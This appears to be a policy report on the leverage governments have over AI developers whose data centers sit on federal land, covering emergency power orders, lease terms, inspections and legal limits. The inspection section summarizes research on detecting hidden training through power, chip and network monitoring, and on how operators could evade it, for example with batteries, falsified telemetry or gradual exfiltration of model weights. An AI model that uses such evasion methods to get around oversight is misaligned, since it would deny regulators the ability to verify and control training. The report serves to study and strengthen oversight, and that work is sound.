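Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary changes to the electricity system during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden shortage of power. The Department of Energy used it in response to 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). Most were hurricanes, heat waves and winter storms.

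In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright applied this power to data centers' backup generators, apparently a new use of it. He offered emergency orders to grid operators across the country. The Texas operator, ERCOT, received one on January 24, and PJM two days later.

Under the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, PJM could direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run as a last resort before it cut off ordinary customers. PJM told the generators' owners that they had to comply. The order was due to expire on January 31, but the department extended it by two days.

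An order to disconnect a data center from the grid does not necessarily turn off its computers. Training can continue if the site's generators can carry the whole load and have enough fuel. A site with backup power only for cooling and storage would have to stop training.

PJM asked the Department of Energy for broader authority before a heat wave that summer. Its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) asked the department to make clear that utilities could help bring backup generators online by "disconnecting large loads from utility source powers". The request covered sites that use at least 50 megawatts, and PJM's new procedures allowed 15 minutes for the switch. The department granted an order and extended it on July 3. The extension, *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), lets PJM call on utilities to carry out the order but doesn't mention disconnection.

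PJM nearly had to use the generators on the evening of July 2. It still hadn't used them by October 15, just after the department issued its ninth such order of the year for PJM, according to *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026).

An energy secretary would have trouble using section 202(c) to stop a training run that looked dangerous. The law covers orders to generate, deliver and transmit electricity, with no mention of withholding it from a customer. In September 2026 a federal appeals court also threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement. The court limited the power to risks to the grid that call for an immediate response from the Energy Department, according to the Congressional Research Service. A dangerous AI model isn't a risk of that kind, except perhaps if it is attacking the grid.

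Building on federal land might even protect a developer from these orders. The January and July orders exempted generators that serve critical needs, including those at defense facilities. If the Army gets its secure section of the data center at Fort Bliss, the site's operator could argue that its generators are exempt.

### Curtailment in Texas

Texas has gone further than the federal government. Utility Dive reported that Senate Bill 6, signed in 2025, requires data centers and other large, noncritical users on ERCOT's transmission grid to accept power cuts when the operator must shed load to prevent a wider blackout. They can also join a program that pays them to reduce their demand earlier.

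In July 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission applied the law to a planned 260-megawatt AI data center that the computing company Crusoe was developing with Google beside a wind farm. The data center must be able to cut its whole load within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction and will receive no compensation for doing so, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). ERCOT should give at least an hour's notice "when practicable". If necessary, the site must be physically disconnected at the breaker, according to Utility Dive.

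Crusoe argued that such a fast shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission replied that the grid's needs came first and that the companies had accepted this risk in return for a quicker connection. A training run is unlikely to lose much data, since 30 minutes is plenty of time to save its progress. Hardware damage is more plausible, because turning thousands of chips off and on stresses parts that might otherwise have kept working.

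The companies also objected to the size of the cut. A neighboring 265-megawatt data center uses the same wind farm, so the two sites together must cut about 525 megawatts in an emergency, nearly twice what the wind farm can produce. The commission reasoned that if only one data center stopped, the other would use the wind power that the public grid needed.

Texas can also order data centers to disconnect if they drop offline during brief disturbances, under rules described in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. These ERCOT rules would not apply at Fort Bliss, because El Paso is on the western grid.

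The state can also exert leverage, more slowly, through the queue for new grid connections. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the grid, after some developers had failed to answer a survey about water and power use. The audit covers each project's ownership, funding and source of electricity. ERCOT postponed the next phase of its connection study until the audit was finished. The queue gave Abbott a way to get information from developers without threatening computers already running. An official who wanted to know about a site's security or planned training runs could try the same approach, though a court might ask what those had to do with the grid.

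This leverage is also limited because Texas wants the investment. In September the commission dropped a nonrefundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

### Sites with their own power plants

The plans for Portsmouth and Savannah River include new power plants, which would make the data centers less dependent on a utility. At Savannah River, NNSA expects the site's generators to run on natural gas at first and nuclear power later. They would have about twice the capacity the data center needs, so half of them could fail without stopping the computers.

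A gas plant depends on its pipeline, however. An 800-megawatt plant burns about 130 million cubic feet of gas a day, too much to store easily on site. The pipeline company would have duties to its customers, so the government couldn't simply tell it to close the valve. A nuclear reactor can often run for more than a year between refuelings, but it needs federal approval to operate. Moving from gas to nuclear would therefore make the site harder to cut off quickly but give federal regulators more control over it in the long run.

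Most of these sites will probably want a grid connection for backup or to sell spare power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, worries that large data centers will draw on the grid when their own plants fail. Some of the connection options it has set out for PJM's region require equipment that limits how much power a site can draw under certain conditions, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. In a shortage, the energy secretary could also try to order the plant to send its power to the public, much as Texas did with the wind farm.

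A private power plant can also strengthen the landlord's position. If an 800-megawatt gas plant costs $2 billion and stands on the leased land, the tenant could lose $14 billion there instead of $12 billion. In the first case for the example site, where the developer bears the tenant's loss, the developer's total loss rises from $18 billion to $20 billion. At a 10 percent chance of losing the site, the developer should then accept a demand costing up to $2 billion, compared with $1.8 billion before. This wouldn't apply to generators on the private land next to Portsmouth, because the Department of Energy couldn't reclaim that land by ending its lease.

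At Oak Ridge, the federal government would have been both the landlord and, through TVA, the main source of electricity. The Department of Energy suggested that a developer might open a first phase on grid power and add its own generation later. TVA's leverage would then have been greatest in the early years and declined as the developer's own plant supplied more of the power. The tenant would also have needed written approval to connect to federal electrical equipment. Like the approval for subtenants, this would have let the department set conditions before the computers started running.

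## Entry and inspection

Before a government threatens to end a lease or cut off a data center's power, it needs to know what the developer is doing there. The published terms for Oak Ridge let officials onto the site, but they don't mention AI training itself.

### What the leases allow

The Department of Energy could enter the land at Oak Ridge "at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency" without paying. The tenant couldn't ask for a rent reduction if a visit disrupted its work. Any fence must let officials in without notice during an emergency, a term the solicitation doesn't define. Because the solicitation defines the property as tracts of land, a tenant could argue that the right of entry doesn't cover buildings it owns.

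According to Doran and colleagues, recent Army terms for data centers include inspection rights, which are usually more limited in private ground leases. If the government buys computing under an ordinary federal contract, it typically also gets audit rights and security incident reports. The Army might therefore learn much more about the machines it uses at Fort Bliss than about the rest of the building.

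The Oak Ridge terms are more detailed about foreign connections. The tenant and most other participants must disclose them and report changes within 15 business days. Optional clauses require advance notice of new foreign investors and lenders and of changes to the board, along with each director's citizenship and voting rights. The tenant would have to report anyone from a foreign country of concern who would have remote access to the project's equipment, as well as certain equipment, such as machines whose source code came from such a country.

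The list also covers licensing technology to those countries. If the AI developer counts as a project partner, this might include licensing its model to a Chinese company. But the developer wouldn't have to report a large training run or a failed safety test.

These disclosures give the department some leverage, because it can end the lease after a failed review. Doran and colleagues add that inaccurate information can expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act, a federal anti-fraud law.

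### Three depths of inspection

Inspectors could enter the premises, observe the hardware or examine the training. A right of entry helps less at each step:

| Depth | What inspectors do | What they learn | Does a right of entry cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the premises | Walk through the site | Whether the buildings, guards and visible equipment match the lease | Yes, if it includes the buildings |
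| Observing the hardware | Count chips; measure power and network traffic | How much computing is possible, and perhaps whether training is under way | Partly |
| Examining the training | Read code, logs, data and test results | What the developer is training and how it tests the model | No |

Counting chips is useful mainly for checking the developer's reports. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested that large data centers send regulators usage reports, and that inspectors might later check the reports and look for tampered chips.

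A count also sets a limit on how much training is possible. Suppose the example site has 400,000 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training achieves 40 percent of that speed:

400,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second

The 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example site could perform that many operations in about three days. But inspectors can't tell from a count of its chips whether it has trained such a model, or whether the model is dangerous.

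Officials need the developer's records to find that out. They could get the records through cooperation, a clause in the developer's own lease, or legal authority such as a warrant or the power to obtain information under the Defense Production Act.

### What the electricity supply reveals

A training run alternates between calculating and exchanging results. Each cycle takes about a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. Power use is usually less regular when the site is answering customers' requests.

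*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary billing meter wouldn't work.

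An operator can obscure the rhythm by varying how much work the chips do in each cycle. The best disguise in the study escaped detection in 13 percent of runs after a day of monitoring. With this disguise, training an equally good model took 93 percent more computing in small-scale tests.

Batteries could hide the rhythm more cheaply by charging during each pause and discharging during each burst. A developer might have innocent reasons for installing them, as xAI did when it promised batteries to TVA. Inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, but a right to enter the land may not include a right to install one.

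Sites that mix training and inference are a bigger problem. OpenAI plans to do both at Portsmouth, so a power meter there would mostly detect training that everyone already knew about, and it couldn't identify which model was being trained. Power monitoring would be more useful if a developer had promised to stop training at a site, although any small training jobs it was still allowed to run could look similar to prohibited ones.

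Measurements closer to the chips reveal more. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. When they disguised training by mixing small updates to a model with ordinary requests, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a test for the brief dip in power when the weights change raised detection to at least 98 percent.

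*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that records a chip's supply current during permitted work and then flags readings that differ. In the main test, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, probes on 1,000 chips would raise more than 100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. The operator could also undermine the method by secretly training during the original recording, and a minute and a half of this was enough to make it miss one kind of hidden run.

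Chips also provide readings of their own power use, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these readings to detect training without seeing any code, weights or data. This is cheaper than installing probes, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software supplies the readings and could falsify them.

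Power readings are even less reliable for estimating how much hidden work took place, because the energy needed for a calculation depends on things the operator controls, such as the chip's voltage and the number format. The operator can do its declared work efficiently, let inspectors assume the work took more energy, and use the difference for hidden work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. One schedule hid work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. With the most favorable rules for inspectors, which include rerunning the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent. If the same percentage applied to the example site, the hidden work possible over 90 days would be:

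400,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds × 0.059 = about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations

This is more than four times the 2023 reporting threshold, so a small share of a very large site's compute can still support a large training run.

### What network traffic reveals

Encryption hides the contents of traffic entering and leaving a data center, but inspectors can still measure its volume and timing and often see where it goes. A site that only trains models may exchange little data with the outside world, while one that serves customers exchanges data constantly.

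Stolen or secretly copied weights are hard to spot at a site that also carries customer traffic. Sending the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in one burst would take less than three minutes and might attract attention. Spread over a day, the transfer would use about 0.2 percent of the connection's capacity and could easily pass for customer traffic.

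*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic crossing a data center's boundary, so that inspectors could later rerun the work and check that the results matched. The device has to cover every outside connection. It makes the results of hidden training harder to get out, but doesn't directly prevent the training.

Inspectors could learn more by monitoring the connections between servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as more practical than tapping the connections of individual chips, though it reveals less. Either method would require access to the developer's equipment.

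A government could also restrict the network that connects the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests limiting how much data groups of chips can exchange, so that they can answer requests but can't efficiently train a large model together. It also says that it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use alone. A landlord that wanted to prevent large-scale training at a site could put a network limit in both leases, and inspectors could check much of it by looking at the cables and switches.

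### Landlords and cloud providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued earlier, in *Governing Through the Cloud*, that compute providers should help governments oversee AI. Providers would protect the systems, keep records, verify customers' reports and restrict access for customers that broke the rules.

A cloud provider is well placed to inspect AI training because it owns the chips. It already knows from billing who rents them, how many and for how long. Many providers also collect data on power use and on traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues thought this information was probably enough to recognize large-scale training and estimate the computing involved. But the provider would need to see the customer's code and data to check the training data or confirm that a particular safety test was run.

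They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

A government that leases out land has none of the cloud provider's billing records and usually no contract with the developer. At Portsmouth, even SB Energy may know little about the computing, because its customers bring their own chips. OpenAI would in effect be its own cloud provider. The proposal covers companies that act as their own provider, but the government would have to rely on records kept by the company it was checking.

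A landlord also has cruder enforcement powers than a cloud provider. The provider can suspend one customer's account or reduce its computing without closing the data center, while a landlord that ends the ground lease threatens the whole site, including tenants and customers who did nothing wrong.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable government searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace safety inspector wanted to search an Idaho electrical and plumbing business without a warrant, as a federal statute allowed. The owner refused, and the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. Officials can get a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence that the company broke the law.

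The Court makes an exception for industries with a history of close regulation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels. AI developers, which have been regulated much less, could argue that they don't belong on the list either.

A tenant can make a warrant unnecessary by agreeing to inspections in its lease. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), an engineer with Navy contracts had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts. The Supreme Court held that he had given up any claim to keep them private. It later vacated the judgment on other grounds, but the case remains the closest precedent for an inspection clause in a government lease.

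Consent covers only what a reasonable person would understand it to cover. A tenant that accepts the Oak Ridge clause has probably agreed to let officials walk around the site, but not to let them copy disks. A government that wants to read training logs should include that right in the lease.

The government also needs consent from the right company. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), a landlord let police search a rented house. The Supreme Court held that the landlord couldn't consent for the tenant. SB Energy's agreement to inspections might therefore not cover space that OpenAI controls, unless OpenAI agreed to them in its lease.

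Metering electricity can also count as a search. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, searched its customers' homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city wanted to manage its grid, not to find evidence of crimes. Businesses have less privacy protection than homes, but a public utility would have trouble using the same justification if it installed a meter that took more frequent readings to look for hidden training.

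### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Federal inspectors already work full time at privately owned nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors there in the late 1970s. Their powers come from the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the commission inspect the activities it licenses, so those powers don't depend on who owns the land.

Under the commission's rules, a plant must give resident inspectors free office space, open its records to them and let them go wherever its regular employees can. Employees may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

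A data center lease could include similar terms, but they would bind only the companies that signed it. To cover every frontier developer, Congress would have to pass a law, such as one of those proposed to place government evaluators inside AI companies. Inspectors would also need specific limits to enforce, like the detailed operating limits in a nuclear plant's license. The published Oak Ridge terms set no such limits for a training run.

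Even inspectors with full access can miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The damage had developed over several years, while the plant had resident inspectors.

If the Savannah River project gets a commercially licensed reactor to power its hosted data center, Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors could examine the reactor but would have no authority over what the developer trained in the data center.

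## Hosting terms compared with legislation

Congress hasn't given any agency the kind of authority over AI training that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors. A host government can try to fill part of that gap through its leases. This is regulation by contract, which means setting rules for a company through an agreement instead of legislation.

### President Biden's order

The clearest example in AI is *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order that President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each for "frontier AI data centers", which could develop a model roughly equal to the best in existence at the time. Companies that wanted the land would have to accept conditions on how they secured and tested their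 models.

The table compares the order's main conditions with those in the Energy Department's Oak Ridge solicitation, which came out about eight months later under President Trump.

| Subject | January 2025 order | Oak Ridge solicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Follow security standards that cover weights | Propose a security plan; no mention of weights |
| Model evaluations | Sign a memorandum on studying the models' risks | None in the lease requirements |
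| Training | Describe the frontier training planned for the site | Describe who will use the data center and how |
| Government use of models | Offer them for national security work at market rates or better | None required; bidders may offer computing |
| Investors | Report funding; exclude anyone the departments reject on security grounds | Disclose foreign connections; exclude participants if the department requires it |
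| Electricity | Obtain new clean power, matched to use hour by hour | Include new generation of any kind, or work with a new project nearby |
| Chips | Buy a share of advanced chips made in the US, or plan to | Describe which materials come from abroad |
| Spare computing | Plan to offer it to startups and small firms | None |

The order used regulations as well as leases to protect the computers. The defense secretary had a year to issue regulations on protecting hardware at military sites, including penalties for violations, and then had to review the regulations annually. The energy secretary was to impose substantively the same rules at Energy Department sites, as far as the law allowed.

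The condition on evaluations was weaker. A company only had to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The order didn't require a model to pass a test or set consequences for failing one. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, without receiving land in return.

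The memorandum would have covered a wide range of models, including any "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". A developer that trained a model elsewhere and then used the federal site to serve it to customers would still have faced evaluation, though it could have avoided this by keeping the model off the site altogether.

It's less clear who would have signed. The order placed this duty on "non-Federal parties", defined as private companies with a contract with one of the two departments. In a project arranged like Portsmouth, the non-Federal party would be SB Energy's affiliate, so a builder might have had to sign a memorandum about testing OpenAI's models.

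### What survived the revocation

The day after Biden signed the order, the law firm Gibson Dunn suggested in *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) that the Biden and Trump administrations might agree on data centers. Trump did keep the offer of land, but he dropped the conditions.

Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, revoked Biden's in one sentence on July 23, 2025, 190 days after Biden's was issued. It directs departments to offer federal sites and the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It doesn't require companies to secure model weights or allow evaluations, but since it doesn't forbid departments to ask for these things, they had some choice about leaving them out.

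The Energy Department issued its first solicitation, for Idaho National Laboratory, on September 9, only 48 days after the revocation, according to dates from the law firm Perkins Coie. Solicitations for Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed on September 30, and one for Paducah on October 31.

The Oak Ridge terms mostly protect the land and the laboratory's mission, and guard the project against foreign influence. The security plan is probably the most useful part for AI safety. The Department of Energy asked bidders how they would reduce "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". It expected to refine the plan with the winner, and it could require changes for the life of the lease. An official could reasonably argue that the theft of model weights is a cyber risk and demand better protection. But the plan would be a weak basis for demanding tests of whether a model could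 help someone build a weapon.

Bidders also had little reason to compete on security. The security plan was one of 17 parts of the project plan, and the project plan was one of the two least important factors in choosing a winner. The most important were the return to the government and the bidder's finances.

The Department of the Air Force wanted at least fair market value for its land. The Air Force Test Center's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* adds that bidders had to submit a mitigation and contingency plan for energy and water. These terms protect the base and its neighbors but do not affect what a developer trains.

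### Statutes, bills and the White House accord

State legislatures have passed laws that apply directly to frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the one in Illinois. Federal legislation is still only proposed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the proposals. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

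| Measure | Status | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
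| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | New federal regulator, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Federal approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developer liability |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence falls between a contract and a statute. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments to President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A company that backed out wouldn't break a law or risk a lease, but it might fear losing the government's goodwill.

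One clear advantage of the accord over a ground lease is that the developers themselves signed it, so OpenAI's commitments apply no matter who owns the land under its computers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes another voluntary approach, in which developers could seek certification from private bodies that the government licenses and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The government could offer that protection to every frontier developer at once, whereas it can offer a particular site to only one or a few.

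### Coverage and speed

A lease binds only the companies that sign it, and usually only for what happens at one site. The developer at the example site gets four-fifths of its computing elsewhere, so it could move a training run to avoid a condition in the lease. It couldn't avoid SB 53 that way, because the law applies to the developer whichever site it uses.

However, a lease can include stricter terms than the state laws, which mainly require developers to publish, report and submit to audits. A landlord needs the agreement of only one or two companies, so it could ask a developer to pause training after a failed test, which no legislature has yet required.

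A government that hosts training compute can also set terms faster than a legislature can pass them. California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and SB 53 took effect 15 months later. Biden could set lease conditions with a signature. But lease conditions don't affect training until there is a data center on the site. OpenAI expects its first capacity at Portsmouth in 2028, when SB 53 will have been in force for at least two years.

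Leases also last long enough for their definitions to go out of date. Ball criticizes laws that apply to models above a fixed threshold, because today's most advanced model soon becomes ordinary. He would regulate companies instead. This problem would be much worse over a 50-year lease. To address it, Biden's order sensibly defined frontier training relative to the best models at the time.

### Who gets a say

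Legislatures hold hearings and vote in public. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and consider comments on it, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to public property and contracts from that requirement. The Department of Energy asked the public for information before it wrote the Oak Ridge solicitation, but it had no plan to publish a draft of the negotiated terms for comment.

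The public may not see the final hosting terms. Bidders at Oak Ridge could mark business information as confidential, although the Department of Energy would decide what to release under the Freedom of Information Act. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare companies' promises.

State laws set different deadlines for reporting a serious incident, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But each law applies equally to every developer it covers, while two tenants of the same department may negotiate different hosting terms. Biden's order tried to prevent such differences by telling the Energy Department to match the military's hardware rules.

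Legal scholars have worried about government by contract for decades. Terence Daintith called it "the new prerogative" in a 1979 article, *Regulation by Contract*. Britain's Labour government had been using its purchasing power to enforce limits on private-sector pay that Parliament hadn't made law. When Ford gave its workers a 17 percent raise in 1978, against a 5 percent guideline, ministers tried to penalize the company. They dropped the policy that December after losing a vote in the House of Commons. In the United States, Jody Freeman and Martha Minow's collection *Government by Contract* (2009) examines how public accountability can weaken when agencies work through private companies.

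Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that agreements between the Pentagon and individual AI companies are a poor substitute for legislation because they lack its public debate and permanence. The Anthropic dispute supports her point about permanence, since the Pentagon accepted the company's usage restrictions in July 2025 and demanded their removal within seven months.

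Tillipman's criticism is about purchasing, but it applies at least as strongly to leasing land. The Department of Energy wrote that the federal purchasing rules didn't govern the Oak Ridge solicitation, because the department was leasing out property, not buying anything. A safety condition in that lease would therefore also lack the standard clauses and procedures that come with a federal purchase.

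### Enforcement and the courts

Lease penalties can be far larger than statutory ones. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A delay at the example site costs the developer about $16 million a day, so the fine equals the cost of roughly an hour and a half of delay. The expected cost of a 1 percent chance of losing the site could be 180 times the fine.

A government whose only sanction is to end hosting may ignore small violations, such as a test report that arrives two weeks late. Officials are more likely to impose a $1 million fine than to end hosting, because a fine doesn't shut anything down.

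Outsiders can rarely force a government landlord to enforce its hosting terms against an AI developer. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that county health facilities couldn't sue drug companies for breaking price agreements with the federal government, even though the agreements were meant to lower the prices the facilities paid. Neighbors worried about an AI model would have a weaker claim. Statutes often leave enforcement to officials too. California's attorney general brings the cases for fines under SB 53 but, unlike a government landlord, has no rental income from the developer to protect.

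A developer can challenge a statute as unconstitutional without first agreeing to it, but once it has signed a lease, it will mostly have to argue about what the lease means, perhaps in a court that can award only money.

### Durability

Biden's order wasn't a contract, so its revocation doesn't show that contract conditions are fragile. If a department had signed a lease with the order's conditions before July 2025, revoking the order wouldn't have removed them from the lease. The new administration would have had to waive them or negotiate them away. The tenant would probably have been happy to agree, and the change wouldn't have required a vote in Congress.

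Some contract rules have lasted a long time because successive presidents wanted them. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment, and the order stayed in force for 59 years, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A safety condition in AI leases could likewise last for decades if both parties supported it, but one president could stop adding it to new leases in a day.

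A statute is harder to undo than hosting terms are, and easier to strengthen without the companies' consent. When Congress reformed military housing, the Department of Defense still had to ask its existing partners to accept some of the changes. A host government that forgot to include a testing duty in a 50-year lease could likewise need the company's consent to add one later.

### The argument for using contracts

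The argument that a host government should use its leases to regulate AI developers has three premises:

1. Developers need the government's sites.
2. They will accept conditions to get them.
3. The government can hold them to those conditions.

Developers want large sites with power, but they can also build on private land. SB Energy has applied to put much of the Portsmouth complex on private land beside the federal site. Owning land also isn't enough for the government to attract a developer. At Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, potential bidders told the Air Force that they wouldn't submit any proposals for an AI data center, as Miller reported in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, though they may have preferred the four other bases where the Air Force had offered land at the same time.

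What a developer will accept depends on how much better the government's site is than the alternative. Suppose federal land would let the developer open the example site six months sooner than private land would. It hasn't bought the chips yet, so a delay would cost it only the lost business, about a third of the usual $0.5 billion a month:

6 × $0.5 billion × 1/3 = $1 billion

If building on government land instead of private land is worth $1 billion to a developer, the developer should accept hosting conditions that cost less than $1 billion in total. A series of safety tests that cost $50 million would use up only 5% of that benefit. But if building on private land were just as quick and cheap, the developer would have no financial reason to accept even those tests.

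Developers may accept expensive engineering conditions more readily than cheap ones that affect how they run their models. xAI agreed to install batteries and reduce its power use to get electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, while Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract over two uses of Claude.

The argument is weakest on holding developers to their promises, because developers usually haven't made any to the government. The Army's chosen partners, Carlyle and CyrusOne, don't train frontier models. They could promise to let the Army test models at their sites, but only a developer could provide a model to test.

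The agency may also not want to enforce the terms. A department that has spent years getting a data center built will be reluctant to stop it over a missed evaluation. It may also lack the expertise to judge an evaluation. The Oak Ridge solicitation names a real estate contracting officer as the official responsible for administering the lease process. Biden's order addressed the lack of expertise by giving the evaluations to the AI Safety Institute, but the institute couldn't have ended a lease itself.

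Despite these objections, the argument still holds in some cases. It is strongest when a site has electrical power that the developer can't quickly find elsewhere, the developer itself signs the conditions, and an agency with AI expertise checks compliance. Portsmouth may meet the first test, but nothing published shows that it meets the other two.

### Passing duties down to the developer

Government contracts often include flow-down clauses, which require a company to repeat certain terms in its contracts with others. The Oak Ridge solicitation includes one about kickbacks, which the tenant would have to copy into all its subcontracts.

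Copying that clause's wording for AI safety wouldn't work, because the clause defines a subcontract as an agreement to obtain supplies, materials, equipment or services. That definition covers the companies that supply and construct the building, such as the one that pours the concrete. It doesn't cover an AI developer that rents the finished building to train a model, because the developer is a customer.

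A government that wanted to reach the developer could do it in four steps:

1. The ground lease lets the tenant rent the data center only to a developer that accepts a specific list of duties.
2. The developer's lease repeats those duties in full, including any right of inspection.
3. The developer also signs a short agreement with the government, which can then enforce the duties without going through the tenant.
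4. The same duties bind any company that replaces the developer, such as Nvidia if it took over OpenAI's lease at Portsmouth.

In return for the direct agreement, the government could promise to leave the developer in place if the ground lease ends. The agreement should also include penalties short of termination, such as a fixed payment for each day a test report is late. Courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed payment that is out of proportion to the likely harm. The harm from a late safety test is hard to price, so the government might do better to withhold approval for the next building until the report arrives.

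At Portsmouth, the department's best chance to get OpenAI's consent to new duties may come when SB Energy wants more federal land.

### Unconstitutional conditions

The government could refuse to lease land to an AI developer, but the conditions it can attach to a lease are limited. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, it generally can't make a company give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit.

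Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the condition for American groups. It held that the government could decide what its money paid for but couldn't use the money to control the groups' speech outside the program.

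By this reasoning, a lease could probably require a developer to protect the weights it keeps on the site and to allow security tests of models it trains there. A lease would be much harder to defend if it dictated the political content of the developer's model outputs at every data center the developer used. The law is uncertain for terms between these extremes, partly because courts haven't decided how far the First Amendment protects choices about training.

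The doctrine has protected the government's tenants before. In *Rudder v. United States* (1955), the government tried to evict families from public housing in Washington because they refused to sign a statement denying that they belonged to organizations it considered subversive. An appeals court ruled for the families, writing that "The government as landlord is still the government." A court might have less sympathy for a large company whose lawyers negotiated its lease, but the same principle would apply.

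A government has more freedom as a landlord than as an issuer of building permits. Under *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city that demands land from an owner in return for a permit must show that the demand is related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. That rule protects people who want to build on their own property, so it probably wouldn't help a company that wanted to build on government property.

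### The AI Now Institute's proposals

In *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls for a ban on leasing federal land to private developers for AI infrastructure. The ban would also cover supporting projects such as power plants and gas pipelines, so it would rule out Portsmouth and Fort Bliss as planned.

The AI Now Institute wants Congress to set strict conditions by law if a ban isn't possible. Under its proposal, *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, public research institutions would own and operate any data center on federal land. They couldn't use it for weapons research, immigration enforcement or several other purposes. It would have to run on renewable power at every hour of the day and couldn't use diesel generators even for backup. Operators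 would make payments in place of state and local taxes and report every month to a federal agency.

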